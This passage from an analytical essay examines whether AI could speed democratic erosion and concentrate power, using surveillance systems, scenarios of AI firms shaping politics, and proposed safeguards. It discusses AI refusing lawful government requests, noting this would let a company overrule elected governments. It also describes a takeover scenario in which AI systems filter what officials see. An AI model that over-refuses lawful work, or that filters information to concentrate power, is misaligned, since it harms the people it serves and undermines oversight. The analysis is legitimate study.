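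| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | finding suspects | 13 police forces; operators have wide discretion | expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | detecting welfare fraud | more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants | dismantled |
| Lavender | Gaza, by Israel's army | identifying militants | 10% error rate | reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | identifying security threats | collects medical, location and other data on Uyghurs; used for mass detention | expanding |
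| Sfera | Moscow | metro payments by face recognition | 141 people detained for joining protests by 2022 | expanding |

Officials justified four of the systems on grounds of public safety or law enforcement. Moscow presented Sfera as a modernization of its metro, and Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck for its welfare department. Israel's army says that analysts check whether each target meets the criteria of international law, but according to investigative reports, some spent only 20 seconds confirming that the target was male.

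Sania and colleagues conclude that features which help authoritarian rule, such as combining many databases, appear in both democracies and autocracies and don't require very capable AI. The Xinjiang system uses advanced cameras, but the police detain people based on simple rules. The researchers looked for features that enable repression and left features that prevent it for later work, so their study cannot show how common abuse is or whether any of the systems made a democracy erode faster.

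Sfera comes closest to helping a government with the problem of consent. Moscow residents who had joined past protests said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. Rozenshtein also cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies. He says China's government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. But Russia and China were already autocracies, so these examples show how AI helps a government keep power.

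There seems to be no documented case of a government using AI to shorten a fixed term or a notice period. Rulers have gotten around such rules without AI, usually with the help of a loyal court or legislature.

### Reasons to expect less acceleration

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that governments adopt software slowly, and wrote in May 2026 that the most advanced AI had not yet transformed the US executive branch. The government listed 3,611 uses of AI that April, but only about half were in operation or on trial (Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*). Hadshar finds the slow pace worrying because agencies that have bought little AI also have little practice in vetting it, and a crisis could make them suddenly buy a great deal.

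Courts, journalists and opposition parties can use AI too. In Hungary in 2013, an AI system could have found the most damaging clauses of the rushed freedom of information bill within minutes, but it could not have given the opposition the votes to remove them. AI would help most where opponents have the power to act and lack only time or staff, such as in a court facing thousands of urgent cases. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the branches of government will benefit equally, because a president can adopt a new tool with one order, while members of Congress have to agree first. Hadshar expects the wealthiest companies and governments to keep better models and data than everyone else.

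Faster erosion might also provoke more resistance. Voters who would forgive a ruler for breaking one democratic rule per term may desert a ruler who breaks three. Opponents could also unite more easily against several changes in one month than against small ones made one at a time.

But a ruler who can prepare ten laws in a week could still introduce them one at a time, or hold them until an emergency. In that case AI would make the ruler better prepared without making the erosion visibly faster. People may also fail to notice rapid changes if too much else is happening. Neither the historical cases nor the persuasion experiments show which effect would be stronger.

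### Concentrated power without a final step

Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated while the constitution stays intact. She imagines a future United States where AI systems built by large technology companies help parties choose their candidates, and favor those who approve of the companies' actions. Few people have jobs, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. A handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public hears. Voters could still remove the government, but the next one would make the same important decisions.

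80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a longer fictional example, in which a US council of officials and AI executives oversees the country's AI development. Two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other members see. By 2035 the executives could seize control outright but don't need to.

As in Hungary, a ruler in these scenarios who already gets what he wants has little to gain from a sudden seizure of power. Unlike Orbán, whom voters could remove, the executives in these scenarios hold no elected office. Anyone watching only for a suspended parliament would miss this kind of takeover.

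The scenarios also require economic changes far greater than any so far. Hadshar compares governments that rely on AI revenue to oil states, where rulers often depend little on their citizens. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained democratic, perhaps because it already had strong institutions or because its share is lower. If the lower share is the reason, even strong democracies could be in danger once AI provides most of their revenue. Three examples are too few to tell which explanation is right. Some powerful people would also lose out in such a world, so they would have good reason to resist it.

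### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI models to obey the law and to refuse to help stage coups or build secret loyalties into other systems. They wrote in April 2025 that existing rules did not address coups, because AI was still too weak to help much with one.

Such rules would be better at preventing an illegal final step than the erosion before it, because most erosion is legal. A request to draft a new retirement age for judges looks harmless. Fidesz used a new retirement age to force out senior judges in 2012, and Tisza used one in 2026 to remove judges whom Fidesz had chosen. The draft alone would not show which government was weakening a check and which was trying to restore one. If a model refused both requests, a private company's product would be overruling elected governments on a lawful matter.

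Davidson and colleagues recognize that some misuse is hard to tell apart from ordinary lobbying. They suggest that developers keep logs and look for patterns across many sessions, taking the user's role into account. In government, the people reviewing the logs would also have to be independent of the ruler.

Another safeguard is to give several groups access to the most capable systems, so that no leader has a large advantage. The public could use the less dangerous ones, and legislators, auditors and oversight bodies could use the rest. Hadshar would also like judges and investigative journalists to have excellent AI. This fits well with the division into labor, consent and calendar because it gives the checks more labor of their own, but it would not make a legislature restrain a ruler whom its majority supports.

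O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Rozenshtein notes that a president can veto limits on presidential power, so such a law would probably need support from both parties. An approval requirement would also have done little to restrain Fidesz, which held two thirds of the seats in parliament.

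Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler could remove many of these safeguards, but still expect them to help. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and other powerful groups would defend rules that protect them. Many leaders might also seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared. Erdoğan's case gives this last argument some support, since his plan for a stronger presidency had stalled before the failed coup.

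The argument about contracts is weaker, because a government can switch to another supplier or to a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not stop DOGE from using Llama, which is freely downloadable. A government can also pressure the supplier. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute, but a supplier in a country with captured courts could not count on one.

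Some safeguards may also move the danger from one group to another. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for officials to misuse the companies' systems.

### Whether to intervene early or late

Hadshar leaves open whether efforts to prevent such a concentration of power should focus on its early stages or on the final seizure. She suspects that a seizure would often come at the end of a long and confusing process. By then, institutions might have changed so much that today's plans for protecting them would no longer apply. Early problems are also easier to understand, because they arise in a world much like the present one. But people facing a later threat could use better AI to find solutions. She leans toward measures that help at any stage, such as tools for checking facts and forecasting, but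 says she is very uncertain. Davidson considers seizures of power more central than she does.

Opponents faced a similar trade-off in the historical cases. In Hungary in 2011 and Venezuela in 2004, many checks were still working, but the government could present each change as an ordinary reform. By the time the government's purpose was obvious, it controlled most of the bodies that could have stopped it. Opponents risk raising a false alarm if they act early, but if they wait for proof, there may be no independent court left to hear their case.

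If AI shortens the erosion stage, opponents who wait are more likely to respond too late. Suppose they need 18 months to recognize the pattern and another 18 to build a response, such as a technical office for the courts or a coalition to pass a new law. They would finish two years before the end of a 60-month erosion, but four months after the end of a 32-month one.
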